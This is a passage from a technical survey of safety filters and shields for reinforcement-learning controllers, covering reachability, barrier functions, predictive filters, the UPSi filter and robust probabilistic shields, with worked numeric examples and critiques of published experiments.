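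The cart's safe set is obvious, but for a machine with momentum the designer has to compute it. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds the largest possible safe set. It assigns each state a value V(x), the smallest signed distance to the limits that the system will ever have under the best possible control and the worst possible disturbance. States with V(x) ≥ 0 are safe.

The car is half a metre from the edge of its lane. If it drifts towards the edge at 1 m/s, it needs 0.17 metres to stop, so V is 0.33. At 2 m/s it needs 0.67 metres, so V is −0.17. If wind can push the car towards the edge with an acceleration of up to 0.5 m/s², the car's braking falls from 3 m/s² to as little as 2.5 m/s². At 1.7 m/s the car needs 0.48 metres to stop without wind and 0.58 metres in the strongest wind, so this state is safe without wind but unsafe in the strongest wind.

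The computation treats control as a game. In discrete time, V satisfies

V(x) = min( m(x), max over u of min over w of V(f(x, u, w)) ),

where m(x) is the present distance to the limits, negative outside them. The controller picks u, and the disturbance then takes the value in the uncertainty set that does most harm. A program starts with V = m at every point of a grid and applies the rule until the values stop changing. In continuous time, the rule becomes a partial differential equation.

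A learned model supplies the uncertainty set, which can vary from state to state. Wabersich and colleagues note that a safe set computed for a large uncertainty set remains valid for any smaller one inside it. A designer can therefore start with a cautious bound and recompute V as data arrive. As a real quadrotor learned to follow a vertical path, its safe set grew in this way until the quadrotor could perform the task.

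The standard filter allows every proposed action until V falls to a small threshold, then applies the action that keeps V as high as possible. It intervenes as late as possible, but the sudden switches can make the control signal chatter, and the substitute action may be far from the proposed one. Blending the two actions near the threshold reduces the chatter.

The main obstacle is the size of the grid. For a pendulum with two state variables, Wabersich and colleagues used 101 × 201 points, and the computation took about a minute on a laptop. With 100 points per variable, a system with six variables would need 10¹² points. Splitting the system into parts and reusing earlier solutions help, but an update for a ten-dimensional quadrotor model still took 207 seconds on average.

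### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function describes the safe set by a formula, so the filter needs no grid. The designer chooses a function h that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. The filter then limits how fast h can fall. In discrete time, the condition is

h(x') ≥ (1 − γ)h(x),

with γ between 0 and 1. The closer the system is to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach it.

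For the right-hand end of the cart's track, let h(x) = 1 − x. The condition becomes u + w ≤ γ(1 − x), and since it must hold for the worst disturbance,

u ≤ γ(1 − x) − 0.1.

At x = 0.7, γ = 1 allows a move of 0.2, as before. With γ = 0.5 the filter allows only 0.05, so the cart starts slowing down earlier and moves more smoothly. However, the filter would now also change a proposal of 0.2, which is harmless.

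The 0.1 in this formula is the margin for error. If the designer leaves it out, the cart can run off the track, but not far. With γ = 0.5, the formula at x = 1.2 requires a push of at least 0.1 towards the middle, which cancels the worst disturbance, so a cart that starts on the track never gets beyond 1.2. In general, the overshoot is at most the largest disturbance divided by γ. Control engineers call this property input-to-state safety. A designer who knows the error bound can instead move the limit inwards by the possible overshoot. Wabersich and colleagues describe a Segway whose filter relied on an inaccurate model. The Segway slightly exceeded its pitch limits, and a learned correction to the model brought it back within them.

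These filters are fast. If the action u enters the dynamics linearly, as it does in many machines, the condition is a linear constraint on u, and finding the closest permitted action is a small quadratic program. One such filter ran on the onboard computer of a racing drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour.

The hard part is finding an h such that, at every state in the safe set, some permitted action satisfies the condition. For the car, distance to the edge of the lane does not work, because braking changes the speed first and the position only later. Distance minus stopping distance works, but there is no established general method for finding h for complex machines with limited motors.

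### Predictive safety filters and model predictive shielding

A predictive safety filter computes only the part of the safe set it needs at the moment. It searches for a backup plan of N actions that respects the limits and ends in a terminal set, with the first action as close as possible to the agent's proposal. As in MPC, the filter plans again after each action, so the machine never has to enter the terminal set as long as it still could. The terminal set can therefore be small and simple, such as a state of rest.

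With a disturbance, the plan must satisfy the tightened limits from robust MPC, which for the cart are 0.9 after one step and 0.85 after two. From x = 0.7, the proposed move of 0.3 would put the planned position at 1.0, above the 0.9 limit, so the filter again returns 0.2. The plan can then move the cart by −0.1 to reach 0.8, which is in the terminal set. The proof of recursive feasibility from robust MPC still applies because the agent's proposal affects only the cost, not the constraints.

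Wabersich and colleagues describe a version of the safety filter for learned models. It tightens the limits by a fraction that grows along the plan and allows the plan to pass only through regions where the model's error set is small enough. They report testing it on a simulated quadrotor while an algorithm tuned the landing controller. The quadrotor repeatedly hit the ground without the filter but did not crash in 240 episodes with it, and the final controller needed no corrections. The error bound was meant to hold with 90% probability. However, the constants in the safety theorem are hard to compute, so designers choose the margins by tuning and check them statistically. In the quadrotor test, the limits tightened by about 1% per planned step.

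Model predictive shielding, which Osbert Bastani applied to reinforcement learning for nonlinear systems in 2021, simulates a fixed backup controller instead of searching for a plan. The filter predicts the result of the proposed action and simulates the backup controller from there. It allows the action if the simulation stays within the limits and reaches a region that the backup controller can keep the system inside. Otherwise, the backup controller acts.

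Suppose the cart's backup controller moves it halfway to the middle, up to a maximum of 0.3 per move. Once the cart is within 0.3 of the middle, this controller can keep it there forever. After a proposed move of 0.2 from x = 0.7, the worst-case positions are 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, so the proposal passes. A proposed move of 0.3 fails because it could take the cart to 1.1. The backup controller then moves the cart by −0.3, whereas a filter that looks for the safe action closest to the proposal would have returned 0.2.

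Simulating one backup controller takes less computation than optimising a plan, but the method rejects every action from which that controller cannot recover, so the choice of controller matters a great deal. Wabersich and colleagues cite a study of a related method that combines a backup controller with a barrier function. In that study, a well-designed backup controller gave a safe set close to the largest possible one.

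### A comparison on a pendulum

Wabersich and colleagues tested the main types of filter on the same simulated pendulum, which had to stay within 0.3 radians of upright. Its motor can hold it still only within about 0.15 radians of upright, so it will fall if it comes to rest beyond that angle. For six seconds the agent proposed full torque in alternating directions, which would have broken the limits without a filter. The model was exact and there was no disturbance.

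| Filter | Safe set | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to a fixed linear controller | Small | Strong chatter |
| Hamilton-Jacobi | Close to the largest possible | Less chatter |
| Barrier function | Smaller than Hamilton-Jacobi | Smooth |
| Predictive, 20 steps (1 second) | Close to the largest possible | Smooth, with the smallest total change to the agent's actions |
| Predictive, 2 steps | Small | Largest total change |

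The 20-step filter needed several orders of magnitude more computation during operation than the others. An ideal filter that knew all future proposals did far better than any of the practical filters. It overrode the agent for about the first two seconds and then accepted every proposal. The practical filters differed little by comparison, so in this test the lack of foresight affected performance more than the choice of method did. The test used an agent that tries to break the limits, which is an extreme case, and the gap may be smaller for a trained agent.

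### Keeping plans where a learned model is reliable

A predictive filter with a learned model tends to find unsafe plans that the model wrongly predicts are safe, because its optimiser searches for any plan that passes the model's check. A fixed backup controller largely avoids this problem. Suppose that 100 possible plans would all break the limits in reality, and that the model wrongly predicts each is safe with a probability of 2%, independently of the others. A filter that checks one fixed plan would make a mistake 2% of the time, while one that searches all 100 would find a plan that wrongly passes with a probability of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

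This is known as model exploitation. An error bound that holds for all states and actions at once prevents it, because then no unsafe plan can pass the model's check. A bound with 98% coverage at each point separately is not enough to prevent it.

Ensembles of neural networks provide neither kind of bound. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* presents UPSi, a filter that uses an ensemble but restricts its plans to regions where the aleatoric share of the predicted variance, averaged over the state variables, exceeds a threshold. The threshold was between 0.7 and 0.9 in the tests. In the earlier example of three networks that predict the cart's error, the share is 0.97 near the data and 0.06 on the unvisited stretch, so plans would have to avoid that stretch if the threshold were 0.9.

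Inside this certain region, UPSi builds a tube of ellipsoids around its planned trajectory. Each new ellipsoid has to cover three things:

- the previous ellipsoid, stretched or shrunk by a linear approximation of the model and by a feedback correction,
- the random disturbance, which the ensemble estimates,
- the error of the linear approximation.

In one dimension an ellipsoid is an interval, and the half-widths add up. If the previous half-width is 0.1 and the model stretches it by 1.2, it becomes 0.12. The disturbance adds 0.03 and the approximation error adds 0.005, so the new half-width is 0.155.

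In several dimensions the sum of two ellipsoids is generally not an ellipsoid, so UPSi encloses it in a larger one. If matrices A and B describe the two shapes, the matrix

(1 + 1/β)A + (1 + β)B

describes an ellipsoid that contains their sum, for any positive β. UPSi uses β = √(trace A / trace B), which minimises the trace of the result. In one dimension this choice gives the exact sum.

The filter then looks for a plan whose ellipsoids all lie within the limits and the certain region, with the last one inside the terminal set. To keep each whole ellipsoid in the certain region, the paper requires a ball around each planned state and action to lie inside that region. The ball's radius is the possible deviation from the plan multiplied by a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the aleatoric share can change. This radius is large enough if the constant is at least 1. If the constant is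 smaller, the ball may not cover all possible deviations, and the radius should be the deviation itself.

Besides the earlier assumptions about the ensemble, the guarantee requires a known bound on the disturbance and known Lipschitz constants for the system. UPSi also needs an initial controller that can keep the system in a safe region while it collects the first data. The proof that a plan will always exist also assumes that replanning never produces larger ellipsoids than those in the old plan.

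The paper checked the ellipsoids by simulating a cartpole (a cart balancing a pole) 100,000 times from the same starting state with the same sequence of planned actions. The simulated states always stayed inside the predicted ellipsoids. This supports the formulas, but random simulations seldom come near the worst case. The test also assumed that the disturbance bound and Lipschitz constants were known and that the model was accurate along the whole trajectory, so it did not test whether UPSi can detect where its model is unreliable.

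### Tests of UPSi during learning

A second set of tests used UPSi while an agent was learning. The agent trained with model-based policy optimization (MBPO), a reinforcement-learning method that generates extra training data with a learned model. The paper compared UPSi with XMPSC, an earlier filter that also uses an ensemble but has no certainty constraint, and with two unfiltered methods, MBPO on its own and soft actor-critic (SAC), which uses no model. There were three simulated tasks, each with eight random seeds:

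- a pendulum that had to swing up without entering a forbidden range of angles,
- a cartpole that had to move one metre while keeping its pole within 24 degrees of upright,
- a drone with 12 state variables that had to climb half a metre without tilting by more than 10 degrees.

UPSi achieved about the same reward as the other methods, with fewer violations during learning than XMPSC. The improvement was larger for the cartpole and the drone, which the paper suggests is because model exploitation is a bigger problem when there are more dimensions. UPSi also found a plan more often, although it changed more of the agent's actions. The ranges in the table are across seeds.

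| | Pendulum | Cartpole | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps without a plan, UPSi | 0.04% | 0.75% | 0.42% |
| Training steps without a plan, XMPSC | 0.56% | 7.15% | 0.65% |
| Actions changed in evaluation, UPSi | 11–52% | 46–96% | 81–100% |
| Actions changed in evaluation, XMPSC | 0–50% | 0–80% | 0–39% |
| Computing time per step, UPSi | 0.04–0.10 s | 0.27–1.7 s | 10–26 s |
| Computing time per step, XMPSC | 0.25–0.96 s | 0.41–9.1 s | 4.7–37 s |

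Some of the difference may come from tuning. The paper used a grid search to choose UPSi's settings for these tasks, but took XMPSC's settings from the earlier publication, which used similar tasks. UPSi is also currently too slow for a real drone, which cannot wait ten seconds for each action.

More importantly, the learning tests used a simplified version of UPSi that has no formal guarantee:

- It added variances instead of half-widths and ignored the error of the linear approximation. Two contributions of 0.1 then give a half-width of 0.14 instead of 0.2.
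- It required only the planned states and actions to be in the certain region, not the whole ellipsoids.
- It used no feedback correction. This alone would normally make the ellipsoids larger without invalidating them.
- It estimated the terminal set from the starting points of earlier successful plans, without proving that the set was invariant.
- It allowed plans to break the limits at a high cost. If there was still no solution, it followed the last valid plan, and when that ran out, it applied the agent's own action.

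The ellipsoids were also scaled to contain only 95% of the predicted distribution for the cartpole, 70% for the pendulum and 40% for the drone. The experiments are therefore evidence that avoiding uncertain regions helps in practice, but they do not test the guarantee.

### Agents that propose several manoeuvres

Most filters take a single proposed action, but some agents produce several options with a probability for each. Suppose an agent driving a car assigns a probability of 60% to passing an obstacle on the right and 40% to passing it on the left. If a wall blocks the right, a filter that picks the safe action closest to the more probable option may stop the car in front of the wall, which keeps it safe but prevents it from reaching its destination.

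Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, treat a learned policy's options as a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of normal distributions over whole trajectories. Their filter looks for the trajectory within the limits that has the highest probability density under the mixture. When the preferred option is blocked, the optimiser can move to another without a separate switching rule. The filter solves one optimisation problem per step, however many options there are.

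They tested it in 100 simulated parking scenarios with four possible goals. In half of the scenarios, a wall blocked the options the agent initially preferred. The table gives the number of successes out of 50 for two planning horizons.

| Filter | Blocked, 1 s | Blocked, 2 s | Open, 1 s | Open, 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely option only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Each option separately, then the best result | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
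| Whole mixture | 48 | 50 | 50 | 49 |

None of the filters caused a collision, so the new filter's benefit was in completing the task. With four options and the longer horizon, it took about 80 milliseconds per step, within the car's 100-millisecond control interval. Filtering each option separately took 237 to 351 milliseconds on average.

The filter assumes an exact model, no disturbance and stationary obstacles. It has no terminal set, so a plan may not exist at the next step. Using it with an uncertain model would require the margins and terminal sets described above. Jun and Joa also derive a limit on how much the filter can reduce the reward, based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The limit requires this divergence to be finite. But the divergence is infinite if the filter always returns one definite action where the agent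 had a continuous range of possible actions, so the limit is of little use for the filter they tested.

### Learning the filter without a model

Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, address two other drawbacks of predictive filters, their need for an accurate model and their computing time. For a linear system, a predictive filter is a quadratic program whose constraints depend on the model. Yin and colleagues keep the form of the program but learn the numbers in its constraints by reinforcement learning. The filter loses reward for each violation and for each change to a proposed action, and earns a bonus when it leaves the action almost unchanged. It runs a small, fixed number of solver iterations, typically ten. On the cartpole, it needed about 1/36 as many arithmetic operations as an ordinary predictive filter.

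The filter learns from violations, so it still has to be trained somewhere, which in the experiments was a simulator. The agent was a standard controller with added noise. With the learned filter, there were no violations in the 100 test episodes for each setting. If the episodes are independent, this is still compatible with violations in up to about 3% of episodes, at 95% confidence.

The ordinary predictive filter did worse in the hardest settings. On the cartpole, it used a linear approximation of a nonlinear system and left no margin for the approximation's error. Such a filter can be worse than none. In one tracking test, this one violated the limits on 68% of steps, compared with 23% without a filter.

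The ordinary filter also reached states where it had no solution on a simple linear system for which its model was exact. Yin and colleagues attribute such failures to its short planning horizon. But the noise affected only the proposed actions, which the filter can override. A filter with an exact model and a valid terminal set should therefore, once it has a solution, have one at every later step. The terminal set, the starting states or the solver probably did not meet the conditions of the theory, so the comparison provides little evidence about a well-designed predictive filter. On a system of four water tanks, where the ordinary filter worked at every noise level, it changed the agent's actions less than the learned filter did.

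Yin and colleagues also provide a way to verify the learned filter after training. It involves solving an optimisation problem to look for a state in the safe set and a proposed action that, even after filtering, would take the system out of the set. If no such pair exists, the filter is safe for every agent. Although the filter can learn without a model, this check requires a known linear model without disturbances. It also assumes that the solver runs until it converges, rather than for just ten iterations. Because the problem is hard to solve exactly, they suggest a relaxation that can confirm safety but may fail to do so for a safe filter. They report no completed check for the filters they tested.

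## Shields for finite models with uncertain transition probabilities

The filters in the previous section handle continuous states and actions. A shield uses a finite model instead, so a program can examine every state in advance and store the allowed actions for each. At runtime, the shield only looks up the current state. The uncertainty intervals in such a model apply to the probability that each action leads to each next state, instead of to distances or speeds.

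### From a safety rule to a list of allowed actions

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shields to reinforcement learning. One of its examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Each second, 1 to 2 litres flow in if the valve is open, and 0 to 1 litre flows out whether it is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in position for at least three seconds after each change to limit wear. The agent's task is to save energy.

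The designer writes the safety rule in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. A program turns the rule into an automaton, a machine that changes state with every observation and action and enters an error state when the tank breaks the rule. Here the automaton tracks how long ago the valve last moved. A second automaton, called the abstraction, describes what the tank can physically do. For example, the level can rise by 0 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open.

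Together, the two automata define a game with 602 states between the controller, which picks the actions, and an opponent, which picks any outcome the abstraction permits. The controller loses if the game reaches the error state. A program solves the game backwards. It marks the error state as dangerous, then marks every state from which the opponent can force the game into a dangerous state, and repeats this until it finds no more. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) states that the computing time grows only in proportion to the size of the game. The unmarked states form the winning region, the finite counterpart of a robustly invariant set. The shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in this region.

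In the tank example, the shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres, which would bring a tank at 94 litres to the 100-litre limit. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank can lose 3 litres before a closed valve may open again.

A shield can give the agent the list of allowed actions before it chooses, or replace a forbidden action afterwards. Könighofer and colleagues call these pre-shielding and post-shielding. Pre-shielding is easy to add to learning algorithms that accept a list of forbidden actions. Post-shielding works with any agent, including one already trained, but it can disrupt learning if the agent credits the reward to an action that the shield replaced. A post-shield also has to stay in place after training, because the agent may never learn to avoid the actions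 the shield replaces.

The guarantee is absolute as long as the abstraction includes everything the tank can do. If the tank does something else, such as gaining 3 litres in a second, the controller counts as having won the game, and the shield then allows every action. Engineers who deploy such a shield should therefore treat any observation that contradicts the abstraction as an alarm.

### Limiting the probability of breaking the rule

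Many machines have no entirely risk-free action, so a shield blocks almost every action if its abstraction includes every conceivable failure. Probabilistic shields, which go back at least to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), replace the game with a Markov decision process (MDP), a model that assigns a probability to each outcome of an action. In Könighofer and colleagues' version, the shield computes the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within the next h steps after each action, and blocks the action if this probability exceeds a threshold. As with unbounded noise, this limit on risk can cover only a finite number of steps.

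Like a chance constraint on each step, this rule does not limit the risk of a whole run. Suppose a delivery robot can choose between a long, risk-free route and a shortcut with a 2% chance of a collision, and the probability of ever colliding must be at most 5%. After one shortcut, the robot could take the long route on all later trips, so the shield rates the shortcut at 2% and allows it. It does the same on the next trip. A robot that takes ten shortcuts has an 18% chance of a collision, even though the shield approved each one. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but prefer the rule because shields that count past risks tend to be conservative and hard to compute.

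*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield of this kind can cap the total risk without restricting some safe agents. The proof uses a coin toss that sends the agent to one of two states. Each state offers a harmless action and a fatal one, which always leads to failure, and the total probability of failure may be at most 50%. An agent that takes the fatal action only after heads, or only after tails, meets this limit, but one that takes it in both cases always fails. After heads, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done after tails, so it must either block some safe agents or let an unsafe one through.

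*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) avoids the problem by requiring the agent, before each step, to divide its remaining permitted risk among the possible next states. In the coin-toss example, the agent can assign 100% to heads and 0% to tails, or the reverse, but not 100% to both. This caps the total risk without excluding any safe behaviour, but the method requires exact transition probabilities.

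### Intervals from counted outcomes

In practice, the probabilities come from data, and a point estimate can be too low by chance. If two of 100 test runs of the shortcut end in a collision, the estimate is 2%, but the true probability could easily be 6%. The Clopper-Pearson interval measures this uncertainty exactly. With k bad outcomes in N independent trials, its upper end u and lower end l satisfy

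P(at most k bad outcomes, if the true probability is u) = τ/2

P(at least k bad outcomes, if the true probability is l) = τ/2.

The interval contains the true probability with confidence at least 1 − τ, for any N. If k = 0, the lower end is 0, and if k = N, the upper end is 1.

A simpler method, Hoeffding's inequality, adds and subtracts √(ln(2/τ)/(2N)) from the estimated probability. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) uses this method for its simplicity, but the method does not account for rare events varying less from sample to sample. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the Clopper-Pearson interval always lies inside the Hoeffding interval. The table compares the two intervals at 95% confidence.

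| Collisions | Estimate | Clopper-Pearson interval | Upper end by Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 100 trials | 2% | 0.2% to 7.0% | 15.6% |
| 20 in 1,000 trials | 2% | 1.2% to 3.1% | 6.3% |

The point estimate is within a 5% limit in both cases. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound is within it only with 1,000 trials, and the Hoeffding bound exceeds it even then. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft found in *What Are the Odds?* (2024) that combining tighter intervals with better use of what the designer already knows about the model can reduce the number of samples needed by up to two orders of magnitude.

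The guarantee requires the intervals for all transitions to be correct at once, so the designer uses the union bound again and divides the permitted 5% error equally among the transitions. If the robot's model has 500 states, four actions and two possible outcomes per action, there are 4,000 transitions, and τ becomes 0.05/4,000 = 0.0000125. The upper bound for 20 collisions in 1,000 trials then rises from 3.1% to 4.7%, which still passes.

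This calculation assumes that the designer knows the model's graph, meaning which transitions are possible. Otherwise, the designer must treat every state as a possible outcome of every action, which gives 500 × 500 × 4, or one million, potential transitions. The upper bound then becomes 5.5%, and the shortcut fails.

**Unseen transitions.** A missing graph also makes it impossible to rule out transitions that have never been observed. Suppose 1,000 trials of an action never led to a certain unsafe state. The 95% interval for the probability of that transition still runs from 0 to 0.37%. In the worst case, repeating the action 1,000 times would lead to the unsafe state with a probability of 97.5%. A shield with a long horizon would therefore block an action that has never failed, and no finite amount of data would reduce the upper bound to zero.

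The usual remedy is to assume that every transition that exists has at least a minimum probability p_min. The chance of missing such a transition in N trials is at most (1 − p_min)^N, so

N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p_min)

trials are enough to rule it out with an error probability of δ. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, use this threshold. With p_min = 1% and δ = 5%, it is 299 trials.

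The assumption is hard to check against the same data. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 trials has a 97% chance of not appearing in 299 trials, and the shield would then treat it as impossible. Lowering p_min to 0.01% would cover this fault but require about 30,000 trials for each action in each state.

### Worst-case probabilities

A robust Markov decision process (RMDP) is a model whose transition probabilities lie in given sets. An RMDP in which each probability has its own interval is called an interval MDP. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) builds a shield for such models by combining worst-case probabilities with the division of risk described above.

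They first compute β(s), an upper bound on the probability of ever breaking the rule from state s, if the agent acts as safely as possible and the transition probabilities are as bad as the sets allow. The exact value satisfies

β(s) = 1 if the rule is already broken in s, and otherwise

β(s) = min over actions of max over permitted probabilities P of Σ P(s′) β(s′).

The right-hand side is the worst-case, or robust, Bellman operator. A program applies it repeatedly to every state. If the safety rule depends on the past, as with the valve, each state also includes the state of the rule's automaton.

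For intervals, the inner maximum is easy to find. Suppose an action has three possible next states with β values of 100%, 10% and 0%, and their probabilities lie in the intervals 1–3%, 20–40% and 60–75%. The lower ends add up to 81%, which leaves 19% to distribute. In the worst case, as much of this as the intervals allow goes to the most dangerous state, then to the next most dangerous. The probabilities become 3%, 37% and 60%, for a risk of 3% + 3.7% = 6.7%. With estimates of 2%, 30% and 68%, the risk would be 5%. The lower ends matter too, because a safe outcome may be less likely than estimated.

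Galesloot and colleagues use such worst-case probabilities in a simpler shield that compares each action's risk with a threshold. They compute the shield from a fixed dataset and test it on policies learned from the same data, with 1,000 repetitions on each of four benchmarks. The shield improved performance most when data were scarce. In a Pacman maze with 118,000 states, the worst 1% of runs with the shield did better than the average run without it. But the shield does not account for past risk, so its guarantee has the same weakness as in the ten shortcuts example.

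### The violation budget

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues limit the total risk with a violation budget, the probability of breaking the rule that the agent may still use. It starts at the limit p. At each step, the agent chooses an action, possibly at random, and assigns a budget v(s′) to every possible next state. The shield accepts the choice if two conditions hold:

- each v(s′) is at least β(s′), so that the agent can still keep to its budget from there,
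- the expected value of v(s′) is at most the current budget, even under the worst permitted probabilities.

After the step, the budget of the state that actually occurred becomes the current one.

Suppose the robot starts with a budget of 5%, and the collision probability of the shortcut is at most 3.1%. A collision breaks the rule, so its budget has to be 100%. If v is the budget after a trip without a collision, the second condition requires

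0.031 × 1 + 0.969 × v ≤ 0.05,

so v can be at most about 2.0%. A second shortcut needs 3.1%, so the robot has to take the long route, or choose randomly and take the shortcut with a probability of at most 0.63. On the long route, it keeps its 2.0% for later. A shield that used the point estimate of 2% would leave a budget of 3.1% after the first shortcut and allow a second. If the true probability is 3.1%, the two shortcuts together carry a risk of 6.1%, which exceeds the limit.

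**Soundness.** Every policy that obeys this shield keeps the probability of breaking the rule at or below p, as long as the true transition probabilities lie in the sets. The budget starts at p, cannot rise on average between steps, and must be 100% in any state where the rule is broken, so the probability of reaching such a state cannot exceed p. This holds for runs of any length, both during and after training. The agent always has a permitted choice, because it can take the action with the lowest worst-case risk and assign each next state its β. This choice plays the same role as the shifted plan in the proof of recursive feasibility.

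The confidence that the uncertainty sets contain the true transition probabilities is separate from the permitted risk of a violation, p. If the confidence is 95% and p is 5%, the overall probability of a violation can be up to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05, or nearly 10%, because the dataset may produce sets that miss the true probabilities.

**Near-optimality.** The shield also excludes little that is safe. If the program computes β exactly, then for every policy that is safe under all permitted probabilities, some policy that obeys the shield earns at least as much reward. With an approximate β, the loss is at most 2Bε, where B is the largest possible total reward in absolute value and

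ε = d / (d + p − β(start)).

Here d is the largest error in β. With d = 0.1%, p = 5% and a riskless alternative at the start, ε is about 2%. If the safest behaviour has a risk of 4.9%, ε is 50%, and the bound gives little information.

When the model comes from data, comparing the result with the best safe policy for the true system adds a term of ηH/(κ + ηH), where η is the largest distance between the true probabilities and any in the sets, H bounds the expected number of steps until the outcome is settled, and κ is the margin by which some policy can beat the safety requirement. The term approaches zero as the amount of data grows, but slowly. With η = 1%, H = 50 and κ = 5%, it is still 91%. The theorem therefore shows that performance approaches the optimum, but it doesn't give a useful estimate for a realistic dataset.

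The optimality results also require that what the shield observes determines the agent's full history. Soundness does not need this condition.

### Tests of the robust shield

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their shield on two variants each of three simulated tasks:

- **Media streaming.** The agent fills a data buffer at a slow or a fast rate and loses reward whenever the buffer is empty. In one variant, it may use the fast rate at most 50 times in 100 steps. In the other, the fast rate tends to raise a danger level that must stay at or below 20.
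- **Gridworld.** The agent moves through a 15 × 15 grid towards coloured goals and slips in 10% of its moves. In one variant, it must avoid bombs. In the other, it may touch a bomb but must then reach a medical station within ten steps and stay there for another step.
- **Pacman.** The agent collects coins while a ghost, which moves partly at random, pursues it. In the second variant, Pacman also slips.

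The experiments compared four shields. One used the true probabilities, one used point estimates, and two were robust shields, one with a known graph and one without. The robust shield without a known graph relied on a known p_min. The learned models used 10 to 20,000 samples for each action in each state, and the robust ones had an overall confidence of 95%. All results are averages over three random seeds.

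At small to moderate sample sizes, the shields based on point estimates often missed the required probability of safety, though they frequently earned high rewards. The robust shields met the requirement whenever the program could construct them. With too few samples, as in the slippery Pacman task, the intervals were so wide that even the safest behaviour exceeded the permitted risk, and no shield existed. As the number of samples grew, the robust shields' reward approached that of the shield that used the true probabilities.

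The results support the theory, but each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, too few to confirm the stricter safety levels. Even if all 15 are safe, the violation rate could be as high as 18% at 95% confidence, while the limit was 5% in the ordinary Pacman task and 1% in the gridworld with medical stations. The other four variants had a limit of 50%, which 15 episodes can test better but which is too high for most real machines. The first media-streaming variant is also a weak test of the intervals, because the number of times the agent uses the fast rate does not depend on any unknown probability.

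The robust shield needs its data before training starts. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used a simulator that could try every action in every state, including dangerous ones. For Pacman, they reduced the sampling by leaving the coins out of the safety model, since coins do not affect collisions. That left 4,624 states. With the coins included, each position of Pacman and the ghost would have had up to 2²⁸ possible coin arrangements. At 20,000 samples per state-action pair, the smaller model still requires about 92 million samples for each action.

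### Learning the model during training

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) do without the earlier data collection in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They assume the designer knows the graph but not the probabilities, and that the agent can gather data only by acting from a fixed starting state. The program counts outcomes while the agent trains. After every 1,000 episodes, it updates the intervals and computes a new shield, which normally allows an action if the worst-case risk over the next 100 steps is at most 5%.

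At the start there are no data, so almost every action seems too risky. To keep the agent from getting stuck, the shield then allows all actions whose estimated safety is within one percentage point of the best available. The agent also takes a random action on 5% of steps, ignoring the shield, because otherwise it might never try an action that seems dangerous only for lack of data. In two of the test environments, agents that explored only within the shield missed better routes.

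With these choices, the method does not guarantee the 5% limit during early training. In an episode of 100 steps, about five actions bypass the shield, and the fallback may allow actions with any level of risk. The default intervals also lack a guarantee for finite data. An alternative version uses Hoeffding intervals, which have this guarantee, but it sometimes failed to make them narrow enough. Its guarantee also applies only to a single update, and repeated updates would require intervals that hold at all sample sizes simultaneously. Like the shield of Galesloot and colleagues, on which it builds, the adaptive shield ignores past risk.

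Brorholt and colleagues tested the method in five simulated environments, repeating each setting 100 times. In most of them, the agent broke the safety rule during training about as often as with a shield computed from the true probabilities. The final policies were often much safer than those trained without a shield. In the crossroads environment, where the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding risky one, the failure rate fell from 40% to zero.

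The shield was less successful on an aircraft task. The final policy failed in about 8% of episodes, above the 5% threshold, and the shield used its fallback most of the time. The agent had found an imperfect route early on, and the data from that route made it look safer than alternatives with wider intervals. By restricting unfamiliar actions, the shield then kept the agent on that route and prevented it from finding a safer policy.

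The number of steps the shield looks ahead also has a large effect. In the crossroads environment, the agent took the risky road whenever this number was 75 or less, because the risk lay beyond those steps. The table shows the trade-off in another environment, gravity, in which the agent earns rewards by approaching a gravity well without falling in.

| Shield in the gravity environment | Average reward | Episodes that end in failure |
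|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Adaptive, 6 steps ahead | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| Adaptive, 50 steps ahead | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| Adaptive, 100 steps ahead | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| Adaptive, 200 steps ahead | 1.24 | 1.5% |
| True probabilities, 100 steps ahead | 19.86 | 4.5% |

At 100 steps, the adaptive shield and the shield with the true probabilities have similar failure rates, but the agent earns less than half as much reward with the adaptive one. Uncertainty about the probabilities causes most of that difference, partly by keeping the agent from exploring some routes.

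## Choosing between constrained planning, a safety filter and a shield

Planners, filters and shields all check actions against every outcome in an uncertainty set, so an engineer who has such a set can often choose among them. The table compares typical versions.

| | Robust MPC | Chance-constrained MPC | Safety filter | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dynamics and a bound on the disturbance | Dynamics and the disturbance's distribution, moments or samples | Safety-relevant dynamics and a bound on the disturbance | Finite list of outcomes, often with probability intervals |
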